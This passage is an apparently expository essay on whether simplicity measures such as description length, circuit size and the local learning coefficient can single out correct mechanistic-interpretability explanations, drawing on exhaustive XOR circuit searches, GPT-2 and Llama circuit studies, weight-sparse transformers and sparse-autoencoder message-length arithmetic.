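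The close fit is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems. Both λ and the number of values needed mostly rose during training, so they would be correlated even if each only increased with training time. The theory also predicts a straight line for the logarithm of the number of values, while the paper reports one for the number itself, although the two can look alike over a modest range.

Estimating λ is also difficult. The usual method samples weight settings near the trained ones, but it relies on theoretical assumptions that don't hold for all networks. Its results depend on a sampling setting whose theoretically correct value makes the estimates unstable. Even so, an independent measurement based on rounding ranks the models similarly.

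The rise in λ means that these models became harder to compress as they learned, so more training can't be relied on to make a language model simpler. The rise is still compatible with simplicity bias, because a model that has learned more about text has more to store, and the bias only concerns which function training selects among those that fit equally well.

### From a simple function to a simple mechanism

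The local learning coefficient, λ, depends on the weights as well as the outputs, so it seems closer to a measure of mechanism, but it still does not count some redundant parts. Suppose two neurons in an XOR network both perform the "at least one" check and pass the result on with weights *a* and *b*. If only the sum of the weights matters and it should be 1, the loss rises with (*a* + *b* − 1)². The acceptable region is a strip, so λ is 1/2 for these two weights. With a single neuron, the loss rises with (*a* − 1)² and λ is also 1/2, so the second neuron adds a part to the mechanism without raising the coefficient.

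Training would also be unlikely to remove the duplicate. The network uses a single neuron only when *a* or *b* is exactly zero, which happens at just two points on the line *a* + *b* = 1, so random starting weights would almost never lead there by themselves. An L1 penalty is the same for every split between two positive weights. An L2 penalty on *a* and *b* is lowest when both are 1/2, which keeps both neurons in use. If the L2 penalty also covers the neurons' incoming weights, the one-neuron and two-neuron designs can tie. A penalty on the number of nonzero weights would favour a single neuron, but standard training doesn't include one.

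So a bias toward simple functions supports a preference for simple explanations only if, among networks computing the *same* function, training more often produces those with simpler mechanisms. Among the parity networks studied by He and colleagues, more used three neurons to carry the answer than used two, so a prior based on their frequencies would favour three neurons by almost two to one. This is one task and one way of counting, so it can't establish a general preference for larger mechanisms, but it shows that this condition can fail.

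Even if the premise were true, it would give researchers a reason to prefer the shorter of two explanations they had found, but not, by itself, a reason to be confident in it. Suppose that, for a given function, the probability of each mechanism fell as 2^−L, where L is its length in bits, while the number of mechanisms grew as 2^L. As with Mingard's functions, the two effects would cancel, and the network would be no more likely to use a short mechanism than a long one. But if two particular mechanisms both passed every test, one that was ten bits shorter would still be about a thousand times as likely as the other. To be confident in the shorter one, researchers would also have to rule out most of the longer mechanisms that nobody had written down.

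## Exhaustive searches of very small networks

A computer can list and test every candidate explanation of a network with only a few neurons, including ones nobody would think to propose. Méloux and colleagues did this for networks trained on logical functions such as XOR. Their counts show how many explanations a researcher would have to choose among when using simplicity as the criterion.

### Four searches in an XOR network

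Méloux and colleagues followed two strategies, each involving two searches. In *where-then-what*, they first found a circuit and then worked out what its neurons compute. In *what-then-where*, they started with an algorithm and looked for places in the network that could carry it out.

The circuit search removes some of the network's connections and runs what is left on every possible input. The XOR network described earlier has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. That makes 18 connections, and keeping or removing each one gives 262,144 combinations. Of the resulting circuits, 85 were perfect, meaning that they gave the right answer for all four inputs. There are only 49 ways to keep at least one neuron in each hidden layer, so some of the 85 must use the same neurons with different connections.

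The interpretation search then assigns a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each neuron in a circuit and keeps every assignment that fits the neurons' activations. Several assignments can fit because there is more than one way to choose which activation values count as true.

Suppose a circuit has two neurons in one layer. The first holds 0, 1 or 2 when none, one or both of the inputs are 1. The second holds −0.1, 0 or 1 in the same three cases. The next neuron subtracts twice the second value from the first, which gives 0.2, 1 or 0, and treats anything above 0.5 as true, so the circuit computes XOR. If values above 0.5 count as true for both neurons in the first layer, the first is OR and the second is AND. But if the cutoff is 1.5 for the first and −0.05 for the second, the first is AND and the second is OR. Either way, the output is "OR and not AND", so both assignments fit all four inputs.

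An interchange intervention can distinguish these two assignments. If the circuit runs on (0, 0) but the second neuron is overwritten with 0, its value for (1, 0), the total is 0 and the output is false. The assignment that labels the second neuron OR predicts true, because OR is now true and AND is still false. The other assignment correctly predicts false, and it also passes every other swap of a single neuron.

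The 85 perfect circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. An appendix describes another case with 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 interpretations. These totals overstate the disagreement because some of the formulas that Méloux and colleagues list are equivalent, and the example above suggests that interventions would eliminate some of the others.

In the what-then-where strategy, the algorithm search lists formulas that could describe the network's computation, and the mapping search tries to match each intermediate step of a formula to neurons. Interchange interventions test every match. In the appendix case, four of 56 formulas fitted the network. In the main XOR example, Méloux and colleagues found 159 perfect mappings for just two candidate algorithms, even though they counted only *minimal* mappings, which contain no neurons that could be dropped.

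At least one of the two algorithms must therefore have 80 or more perfect mappings. Choosing the shorter algorithm doesn't narrow these down, because they all place the same algorithm in the network. The Occam factor described earlier could favor an algorithm for having many mappings that fit, but it would not identify which mapping is right.

### Wider networks and more tasks

The number of explanations grew rapidly as Méloux and colleagues made the hidden layers wider. The median number of interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to about 3,700. Singling out one of 38 interpretations takes about 5 bits and singling out one of 910,000 takes about 20, so a tie-breaking rule must supply much more information in the wider networks.

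One reason is spare capacity. Two hidden neurons are enough to compute XOR, so even the network with six has room for duplicates and partial copies. The counts fell when a network had to learn several functions at once, as expected if the extra tasks used up some of that room. They may also have fallen because a circuit then had to produce several correct answers, which is a stricter test.

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* followed up with more small networks trained on logical tasks. It also found that wider hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits. On simpler tasks, the networks came to rely on a single causal pathway, but their circuits became increasingly redundant. Training methods that encourage sparsity, such as the L1 penalty, correlated only weakly with having a unique circuit. This fits the earlier calculation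 that the L1 penalty for two duplicate neurons is the same however their combined contribution is divided between them.

Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 circuits in a network trained to recognise handwritten digits, although they could search only part of it. The problem therefore also occurs in networks that learn more than a four-row table.

### Does sparsity leave one winner?

Méloux and colleagues say that simplicity or sparsity can't single out one explanation. Their counts support this for mappings, at least if simplicity means the length of the algorithm. For circuits, the claim depends on how many perfect circuits tie for the smallest size. They don't report this number, although they draw the 12 sparsest circuits in an appendix.

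An XOR circuit can have at most 18 connections, so the 85 circuits average nearly five per size. Some must be the same size, but there could still be a single smallest circuit.

Exhaustive tests by He and colleagues show that the number of ties can depend on how strict the test is. They followed one of their parity networks as its weights moved gradually from one stage of training to another, and looked for sets of neurons that carried the answer in more than 90% of swaps. The smallest such sets had three neurons. When the best set scored 94%, three sets passed. When it scored 92%, two passed, and at 91% or lower only the best one did. Scores like these rarely tie exactly. Circuits in the XOR experiment can tie with perfect scores much more easily, because they are tested on four inputs and so have only five possible scores.

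He and colleagues also tested all 16,384 subsets of 14 attention heads in each of six language models the size of the smallest GPT-2. The models had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. At a 90% threshold, every model had exactly one smallest set that passed, so counting parts did select a single explanation in this case.

But Yavuz found a tie in a larger language model answering the *Lion King* riddle. Yavuz selected 12 neurons and overwrote subsets of them with their values from a simpler question whose answer is "Simba". The smallest subsets that changed the answer from "Scar" to "Simba" had four neurons. Yavuz checked the model's written answer for four of these subsets, and it was "Simba" each time. These four subsets shared two neurons, so they were partly different accounts of the same effect.

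With a finer measure of simplicity, such as the length of a description that also includes the exact weight of every connection, two circuits would seldom tie. But the shortest description might win by only a few bits, and a different code could reverse the order, as with the XOR formulas compared earlier. The claim that simplicity can't single out one explanation is therefore too strong for these measures, but a narrow lead is weak evidence that the explanation is right.

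### Should one extra node matter?

Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node should disqualify an entirely different explanation. When hundreds or thousands of explanations pass the tests, their doubt is reasonable even under a prior that strongly favours short descriptions. The smallest explanation could be the most probable one and still be unlikely to be true, because the longer ones may together be more probable.

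The extra node may also contribute to the behavior being explained. In three of the six language models that He and colleagues searched exhaustively, the smallest set of heads passed the 90% threshold by less than one percentage point. With one more head, the best set scored between 98% and 99%. Keeping only the smallest set would leave out a head that prevents most of the remaining failures.

On the other hand, some extra nodes do nothing. If changing a node never affects the output, whatever the other nodes are doing, that is a good reason to drop it from the explanation. The evidence comes from an experiment on the node, and the size of the explanation is only a reason to run that experiment.

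### A tie that no simplicity measure can break

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example small enough to work through completely. A model receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is "A or B". The output therefore always equals X, and either node alone is enough to produce it.

The four possible circuits contain neither node, A alone, B alone, or both. Each circuit sets the nodes it omits to 0. On ordinary inputs, {A}, {B} and {A, B} all give the right output, so the usual test of faithfulness can't distinguish them. The empty circuit always outputs 0, so it fails whenever X is 1.

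A preference for fewer parts rules out {A, B} but leaves {A} and {B} tied. Swapping the names of A and B turns one circuit into the other and leaves the model unchanged, so any measure of simplicity that depends only on the model's structure must give both circuits the same value. This applies to part counts, code lengths and Bayesian priors, provided they respect the symmetry. An arbitrary rule such as alphabetical order could break the tie, but the result would not be evidence about the model.

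*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* offers a faster way to look for small circuits, but it leaves the same tie. It uses *blocking sets*, groups of parts whose disruption breaks any circuit that leaves them all out. Every faithful circuit must include at least one part from each blocking set. If faithful circuits stay faithful when parts are added, the smallest faithful circuit is the smallest set of parts that meets this requirement. In the example, the only blocking set is A and B together, so either node alone is enough.

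Interventions on the nodes do settle the question. The table gives the share of inputs for which each circuit predicts the wrong output, assuming X is 0 and 1 equally often. When an experimenter changes a node that a circuit leaves out, the circuit predicts that the output stays the same.

| Circuit | No intervention | A set to 1 | A set to 0 | B set to 1 | B set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither node | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
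| A alone | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| B alone | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| A and B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Setting B to 1, for example, makes the model output 1 for every input. The circuit {A} omits B, so it predicts that the output will still equal X, which is wrong when X is 0. It also predicts that setting A to 0 will always produce 0, but the model still outputs X because B is a backup.

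Only {A, B} is right every time. It has one more node than either of the simplest circuits, so choosing one of those before running the interventions would have led to a false explanation. The example also answers the question about the extra node, at least for overlapping circuits, because the extra node here is part of the true mechanism.

"A is sufficient" and "B is sufficient" are both true, so {A} and {B} conflict only if we also take each circuit to mean that the omitted node plays no part. Adding that claim is the step from Sober's razor of silence to the razor of denial. Some of the 85 XOR circuits may be compatible in the same way. A researcher who has run only the usual test could report that either pathway is enough, as *Dead Salmons* recommends, instead of choosing one.

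### Restricting the candidates or running more interventions

A and B are a case of overdetermination because each is sufficient alone. The example shows why *Dead Salmons* recommends using more interventions in such cases rather than preferring minimal circuits.

According to the paper, underspecification mainly affects methods that predict something from the activations, such as sparse autoencoders and the probes that memorised random tags. A reasonable remedy for these methods is to restrict the candidate explanations, for example by preferring simpler ones.

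Simplicity helps if we add to the example a third node, C, that also copies X but has no connection to the output. The circuits {A, B} and {A, B, C} then make identical predictions for every intervention on the three nodes, so more of these experiments can't separate them. Parsimony favours {A, B}, which is the right circuit because C doesn't affect the output. But someone who minimises the circuit before intervening, using only ordinary inputs, will also remove either A or B.

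Adding interventions to the test can only shrink the set of perfect explanations or leave it unchanged, provided every candidate is tested on every intervention. An explanation that is perfect on a longer list of interventions is also perfect on any shorter list taken from it.

The mapping search by Méloux and colleagues doesn't meet that condition because it swaps only the neurons included in each mapping. This helps explain how 159 mappings could pass. In the table, by contrast, {A} also has to predict what happens when someone changes B.

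Extra interventions may not break every tie between explanations. The forum post *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* reports that counterfactual tests narrowed the candidates further than observation or intervention alone, but still left explanations with different edges. It suggests that researchers may need to study the network's weights instead of its activations.

### What carries over to large networks

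Searching every candidate explanation in a tiny network can disprove a general claim. For XOR, more than one explanation passes the usual tests, so passing them does not guarantee that an explanation is unique. Because the search covered every candidate, this result can't be due to an algorithm stopping too early. It is also harder to dismiss than a case where different methods find different circuits in a language model, since one of those methods may have worked badly.

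These counts are little help in predicting how many explanations a large network has. The number of explanations rises with wider layers and falls with additional tasks. Language models have far wider layers and far more tasks, and the XOR experiments don't show which effect is stronger. A language model also has many more than four possible inputs, so there are many more on which a circuit could fail. But the number of possible circuits doubles with every additional connection, so listing them all quickly becomes impossible.

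Limited searches in language models suggest that the problem persists but varies from case to case. Yavuz's searches of 12 neurons covered three models with one to two billion parameters. The full group of 12 changed the answer in 28 combinations of a riddle and a model. In 17 of these, two subsets with no shared neurons could each make the model prefer the other answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model only slightly preferred the right answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where its preference was stronger. Yavuz chose the dividing line between slight and stronger preferences after seeing results from one of the models, so the pattern needs checking on new riddles. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also reports results suggesting that non-identifiability persists in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

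The logic of the symmetry argument also holds for larger networks, but exact symmetry is probably rare in trained networks. Two backup neurons will usually have slightly different weights, so one of them will count as simpler by some measure. An explanation that names only that neuron is no better, because it still leaves out the other. Redundant pathways in a large network may also be active only in certain contexts. *Dead Salmons* notes that its example was easy because the right interventions were known in advance, and that finding them in larger networks is an open problem.

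These searches also don't test whether simpler explanations are more often true. Méloux and colleagues trained their networks in the ordinary way, so they had no independent record of which mechanism each one used. Running the same kind of search on networks built by hand, or trained to follow a given algorithm, could show how often the simplest passing explanation matches the known mechanism.

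## Circuit size in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, so researchers search for one good circuit and then check whether it contains unnecessary parts. They therefore use size to judge the quality of a single circuit, as well as to choose between competing ones.

### Faithful, complete and minimal

The usual criteria come from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The circuit it describes contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Roughly, some heads detect that John appears twice, others turn attention away from John, and the *name movers* copy the remaining name to the output.

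To score a circuit C, they replaced the activation of every head outside it with an average taken over similar sentences about three unrelated people. F(C) is the average margin by which the model then prefers Mary to John, measured in *logits*, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. With M for the whole model and ∖ for "without", the three criteria are:

- *Faithfulness*: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
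- *Completeness*: |F(M∖K) − F(C∖K)| is small for every set K of parts of the circuit, so the circuit and the model still behave alike after losing the same parts.
- *Minimality*: for every part v, there is some set K of other parts for which |F(C∖K) − F(C∖(K ∪ {v}))| is large, so each part matters at least when certain others are missing.

A circuit can be minimal in this sense without having the fewest parts. In the earlier "A or B" example, the circuit {A} is faithful but incomplete, because removing A disables the circuit but not the model. The circuit {A, B} is complete, and it is minimal because each node matters once the other is removed. Of the two, only the larger circuit meets all the criteria.

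GPT-2 has backups of this kind. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers, the score fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, though a search for the smallest faithful circuit would have left them out.

The whole model scored 3.56, and the circuit came within 0.46 of that. A smaller version of the circuit, with about half as many heads and no backups, came within 0.1. The smaller version was clearly less complete than the full circuit, because removing whole groups of heads damaged it much more than it damaged the model. Anyone judging by size and faithfulness alone would still have chosen it.

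The full circuit was also incomplete. A search for the set K whose removal would most separate the circuit's score from the model's found one that left a difference of 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. The circuit did better on minimality, since every head could change the score by at least 1% of the model's original score, but that is a low threshold.

### A test for surplus edges

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) judged whether an edge is necessary by comparing its effect with that of edges that are probably useless. They added a random path to a published circuit, removed one of the new edges, and recorded how much the score changed, repeating this at least 1,000 times per circuit. Removing an edge of the original circuit should have a larger effect than 90% of these random removals, and a circuit fails if any of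 its edges falls significantly short.

They tested six circuits. Two came from networks that researchers compiled from programs, so the true circuits were known, and both passed. Two circuits from very small transformers also passed. One continues a repeated sequence, and the other predicts the next variable name in code documentation.

Both circuits from GPT-2 small failed. About 20% of the edges in the name circuit could be removed without making it less faithful, as could about 50% of the edges in a circuit that completes "the war lasted from 1973 to 19" with a later year.

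The name circuit had met Wang and colleagues' own standard for minimality, but that standard counts a part as necessary if removing it matters once certain other parts are gone. Shi and colleagues removed single edges from an otherwise intact circuit. An edge that serves only a backup head could look useless in their test, and cutting it would make the circuit smaller but less complete. The two results are also not strictly comparable because Shi and colleagues counted edges instead of heads and replaced the missing activations differently.

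### Heads, neurons and edges

Counting the circuit's 26 parts understates the size of the explanation, because each part is an attention head. A head in GPT-2 small has about 197,000 weights, so the 26 heads have about five million. The count also leaves out the model's *MLP blocks*, the layers of neurons between the attention layers. Wang and colleagues left these running throughout, and the model could not do the task when they removed every MLP block except the first.

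Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits made of neurons can be smaller than many researchers had expected. Many had avoided counting in neurons because they thought such circuits would be enormous. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion parameters, chooses a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "the secretaries near the cars have". They ranked the model's parts by estimated influence, kept the top ones, and set the rest to their average values.

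Arora and colleagues found that circuit size depended heavily on which units they counted. An MLP block first computes an activation for each neuron and then mixes these activations into an output vector. For similar faithfulness, circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the output vector's entries. They suggest that this is because the block applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes neurons a more natural unit than the mixed outputs.

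Circuits made of neurons were at first somewhat larger than circuits made of features from sparse autoencoders, but a better method of estimating influence closed this gap. About 200 neurons then reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly. The model and the task had not changed, so the earlier difference came partly from a weakness in the search. A reported circuit size is therefore only an upper bound on the size of the smallest circuit.

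The same behaviour looks much less simple when circuit size is measured in edges. Starting from the 1,000 most influential neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness.

Even with the unit fixed, an explanation can have several sizes. The automatic search found 257 neurons that influence Llama's answer when it names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". Strengthening or suppressing a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six, and suppressing "Texas" produced the capitals of other states. The six-group account therefore describes part of how the model reaches its answer, but it is short partly because it omits 234 neurons.

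Recent work makes neurons look like a more reasonable unit of explanation, but an explanation can still involve many neurons even when each is easy to understand. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though these neurons generally represent concepts related to that fact.

Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into one neuron. Almost no neurons in the last layer of an early image model were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. If neurons are this easy to interpret, an explanation can use them directly and avoid the added complexity of a separate dictionary, which was Jenner's objection to sparse autoencoders.

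In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how many neurons one language model needs at a time. For each token, they kept the 320 most active of 4,096 candidate neurons in a layer and set the others to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) then measured how many neurons 23 models needed to keep the increase in loss within the same 2.9%.

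In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to explain what a model does on a single token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. This implies that the largest model has about 35 times as many neurons as the smallest, so naming each one takes about five more bits. Explanations of the larger models are therefore longer, because they have more parts and each part takes more bits to specify.

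### Models trained to have small circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI changed the network instead of the unit of analysis. They trained models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept across many neurons.

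For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, a pruning algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that reached a set accuracy. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, *dense* model that predicted code equally well overall. The circuit for quotation marks had 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head carries that information to the end of the string.

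A circuit for closing nested lists averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The full model failed in this way, and so did dense models of similar ability. This successful prediction is better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's size, because the failure had played no part in finding the circuit.

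Sparser models had smaller circuits but predicted code less well than denser models with the same total number of weights. Larger models improved this trade-off, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of equal ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

It is unclear how much we can learn about ordinary models from these circuits, because in the main comparison a dense model of the same ability needed circuits 16 times larger for the same tasks. A dense model may compute the answer differently, or it may use similar steps spread over more neurons.

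To look for similar steps in a dense model, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside it, with *bridges* that translate activations between them. When they changed the "quote type" signal in a sparse model from double to single and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. The dense model evidently represents the type of quotation mark in a usable form, but this does not show that it processes it through the same nine edges.

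*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) also found that many single weights in sparse models have their own explanation, which is not true of dense models. The sparse circuits are therefore useful as hypotheses about dense models, but researchers still have to test them there.

### Small circuits that the model does not use

A small, accurate circuit can misdescribe even the model it came from. The forum post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* repeated OpenAI's comparison using models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and the result on the third was more mixed. The author then examined whether the circuits matched what the models were doing.

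One test used a nonsense task in which the next word had to be "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The model had no reason to learn this rule, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95% accuracy. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about 10 nodes.

The freedom to choose which nodes to keep helps explain this result. If a model has 10,000 nodes, specifying which 30 to keep takes about 290 bits, while a rule that covers ten names and two target words takes only a few dozen bits. Pruning can therefore build a rule into the choice of nodes, much as Sutter and colleagues' flexible mappings performed computation that appeared to be in the network. A commenter on the post suggested that this could happen if pruning removes important nodes whose effects happen to cancel.

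Pruned circuits for real tasks also differed from the model's own computation. In one model, an attention head attends mainly to the name when the model predicts a pronoun. In the pruned circuit, the same head attends equally to every word. The circuit still gives the right answer because its remaining nodes respond strongly only to names. It is therefore smaller partly because it skips a step the model performs.

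Another task was to complete sentences such as "When Leo was at the store, Rita urged" with a pronoun for the first person. The sentences used for pruning always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by using either the gender of the first name or the opposite of the second name's gender. The full model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it must usually rely on the first name. Across 77 successful pruning runs, the search often found only the rule based on the second name, which fails when both people have the same gender.

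Some of these failures may not apply to OpenAI's own circuits, because OpenAI set removed activations to their averages, while the post's author set them to zero. The author chose zero partly because it usually gave much smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have given more faithful ones, with about 100 more nodes for choosing a pronoun. The post advises against judging methods only by how small a circuit they find at a given accuracy. The evidence supports this, at least when accuracy is measured only on the final output for familiar sentences.

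### Thousands of circuits for one task

The way a researcher removes parts also affects circuit size in GPT-2. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, returned to the task of choosing between two names and varied seven choices that an analyst has to make:

- the objective that guides the search
- the method of replacing removed activations
- the altered sentences that supply the replacements
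- the score for judging a circuit
- the threshold a circuit must reach
- the wording of the prompts
- the random sample of prompts

Every option came from published work. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the rest found none that reached the threshold.

The circuits contained between 10 and 10,000 of the model's 32,491 edges. On a logarithmic scale, the interaction between the replacement method and the altered sentences accounted for 79% of the variation in size. The model and the task were the same throughout, so circuit size mostly reflected how the analyst removed edges. Two circuits found with different methods therefore can't be ranked by simplicity from their sizes alone.

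The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of the edges found in either, partly because the circuits varied so much in size. About 18% of the pairs combined a 10-edge circuit with a 10,000-edge one, and such a pair can't share more than 0.1%. But the two circuits that Chen and colleagues found for this kind of task also share about 4%, even though they are similar in size and both work perfectly.

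Mahale also looked at what an auditor would report. The most common conclusion was that the behaviour is mainly in the model's early layers, and the next most common was that it is mainly in the late layers. In 27% of cases, two analysts working from circuits of equal size would disagree about whether the early, middle or late layers dominate. With random circuits of matching size, they would disagree in 38% of cases, so the search does find something about the model.

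Different circuits could still be interchangeable if they gave the same answers. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found such circuits when only the input sentences varied. In Mahale's wider comparison, two circuits were both right or both wrong on about 60% of examples, almost exactly what chance would produce given how often each was right. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

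Many of these circuits are poor explanations rather than equally good rivals. The smallest reached the threshold on whichever score the analyst was using, but were right on only about half the examples. The largest were right on about 95% of examples and agreed with one another on about 92%, but even that is only slightly more agreement than chance would produce at that accuracy. They agreed mostly because they seldom failed, and they usually failed on different examples.

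## Sparse dictionaries compared by description length

The neurons and attention heads in a circuit are already part of the network, whereas the features of a sparse autoencoder come from a dictionary that a researcher trains and whose size the researcher chooses. An explanation written in these features can therefore look short simply because the complexity is in the dictionary.

The autoencoder's encoder reads a layer's activations and assigns each feature a strength, which is zero for almost all features. The decoder has a direction for each feature. It multiplies each active feature's direction by its strength and adds the results to approximate the original activations. At the word "Canada", for example, the sum might include directions for "country" and "starts with C". Training reduces the reconstruction error while keeping L0, the number of active features, small.

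As in the earlier XOR example, minimising L0 alone leads to a lookup table, here with one feature for every activation pattern in the data. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a milder case, in which a random dictionary of 1,000 features scores better on combined error and sparsity than the best dictionary of two features.

### Activations as a message

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed comparing autoencoders by description length instead. They imagine sending a network's activations to a receiver, to within an agreed error. The sender transmits the decoder once, then lists each token's active features and their strengths. The best autoencoder is the one that meets the error limit with the shortest message. This is the constrained form of minimum description length described earlier.

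With L0 active features out of a dictionary of D, and B bits for each strength, the message for one token takes at most

L0 (B + log₂ D)

bits. The logarithm is the cost of naming a feature. Larger dictionaries usually need fewer active features for the same accuracy, but each feature takes more bits to name. Suppose an autoencoder has 65 active features out of 25,000 and uses 7 bits for each strength. Doubling the dictionary adds one bit per active feature, so it shortens the message only if it removes at least three of the 65.

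Message length alone would allow any decoder, including a complicated network that unpacks a few dense numbers into activations. To rule this out, Ayonrinde and colleagues require *independent additivity*, meaning that the explanation of several features together is roughly the sum of their separate explanations. Without it, a reader might have to study combinations of features, and 25,000 features form about 312 million pairs. An ordinary decoder has this property because it only adds directions.

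This requirement partly answers Jenner's complaint that nobody had said which descriptions were allowed. It also means that the length of the message has to be the sum of a separate length for each feature. But the requirement concerns what people can read, so whether the network itself combines its features by adding them is a separate, empirical question.

### The arithmetic for GPT-2

Ayonrinde and colleagues applied the formula to a public autoencoder for the eighth layer of GPT-2 small, with 65 active features out of 25,000. At 7 bits per strength, each active feature takes about 21.6 bits, for a total of 1,405 bits per token. Sending the layer's 768 activations directly, at 7 bits each, would take 5,376 bits.

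The formula gives an upper bound. For example, it includes about 300 bits for the order in which the sender lists the 65 features, although that order carries no information.

They also calculated the description length for a lookup table with one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so naming an entry takes about 1,999 bits, and adding 7 bits for the strength gives 2,006. The paper prints 13,993, which is 1,999 multiplied by 7 instead of added to it. With the corrected figure, the autoencoder still has the shortest description of the three, but the lookup table's is shorter than that of the dense activations, not more than twice as long.

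A lookup table for a particular dataset needs far fewer bits per token. A billion tokens need only a billion entries, and identifying one takes about 30 bits. The formula would rank this table well ahead of the autoencoder because it omits the bits needed to send the dictionary. Each entry takes 5,376 bits and the sender may use it only once, so counting the dictionary, the table takes more bits than sending the activations directly.

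The autoencoder's dictionary has 25,000 directions of 768 numbers each, or about 134 million bits at 7 bits per number. The autoencoder saves 3,971 bits per token compared with the dense activations, so the total savings exceed the dictionary's size after about 34,000 tokens. Spread over a billion tokens, the dictionary adds only 0.13 bits per token, which is why Ayonrinde and colleagues leave it out when there is a lot of data.

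The bits needed to store a direction still matter for rare features. A feature that saves 10 bits each time it is active offsets them only after about 540 activations, and a feature that memorises one sentence never does. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) includes a similar penalty in its training objective, which has separate terms for the remaining error, the strengths, and each dictionary entry in use.

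A bigger problem with the comparison to dense activations, which Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge, is that the autoencoder captures only 93% of the variance in the activations, while the dense code captures all of it apart from rounding. As a rough correction, a standard result in information theory shows that an ideal code allowed to lose 7% of the variance needs at most ½ log₂(1/0.07), or about 1.9, bits per activation. That is about 1,470 bits for all 768 activations, without any sparse features.

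Most of the apparent reduction in length therefore comes from accepting a larger error. The autoencoder's code is only about 70 bits per token shorter than this ideal code, and at that rate it would take about two million tokens to offset the length of its dictionary. The autoencoder may still be the better explanation, because the ideal code would probably be unreadable. But these numbers don't show that the network's activations are made of sparse features.

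### When a feature should split

Larger dictionaries often replace one feature with several narrower ones, which researchers call *feature splitting*. Some splits are informative, such as dividing "mathematics" into "algebra" and "geometry", but others only lower L0. Ayonrinde and colleagues analyse a simple case in which two features, A and B, can each be on or off. They compare two dictionaries that produce identical reconstructions. One contains A and B. The other contains "A without B", "B without A" and "both", so no two of its features are ever active together.

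An on/off feature that is active with probability *p* costs

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per token on average. Suppose A and B are independent and each is active on 10% of tokens. They are then both active on 1% and each is active alone on 9%. Splitting lowers L0 from 0.20 to 0.19, because "both" now counts once instead of twice. But it raises the description length from 2H(0.1) = 0.938 bits to 2H(0.09) + H(0.01) = 0.954 bits. L0 favours the split and description length opposes it.

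Now suppose A and B are still active on 10% of tokens each, but occur together on 8%. Splitting lowers L0 to 0.12 and the description length to 2H(0.02) + H(0.08) = 0.685 bits, so both measures favour it. When A and B are each active on 10% of tokens, splitting shortens the description if they occur together on more than about 2.5% of tokens.

This seems a sensible rule for deciding when to name a combination, but it depends on coding each feature separately. The two dictionaries distinguish the same four cases, so a code that used the dependence between features would give them the same length, apart from the bits needed to describe the third direction. In the correlated example that length is 0.680 bits. Description length favours one dictionary here because independent additivity rules out the better code. That restriction exists for the reader's benefit, and there is no obvious reason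 why a network would be organised to satisfy it.

### Handwritten digits

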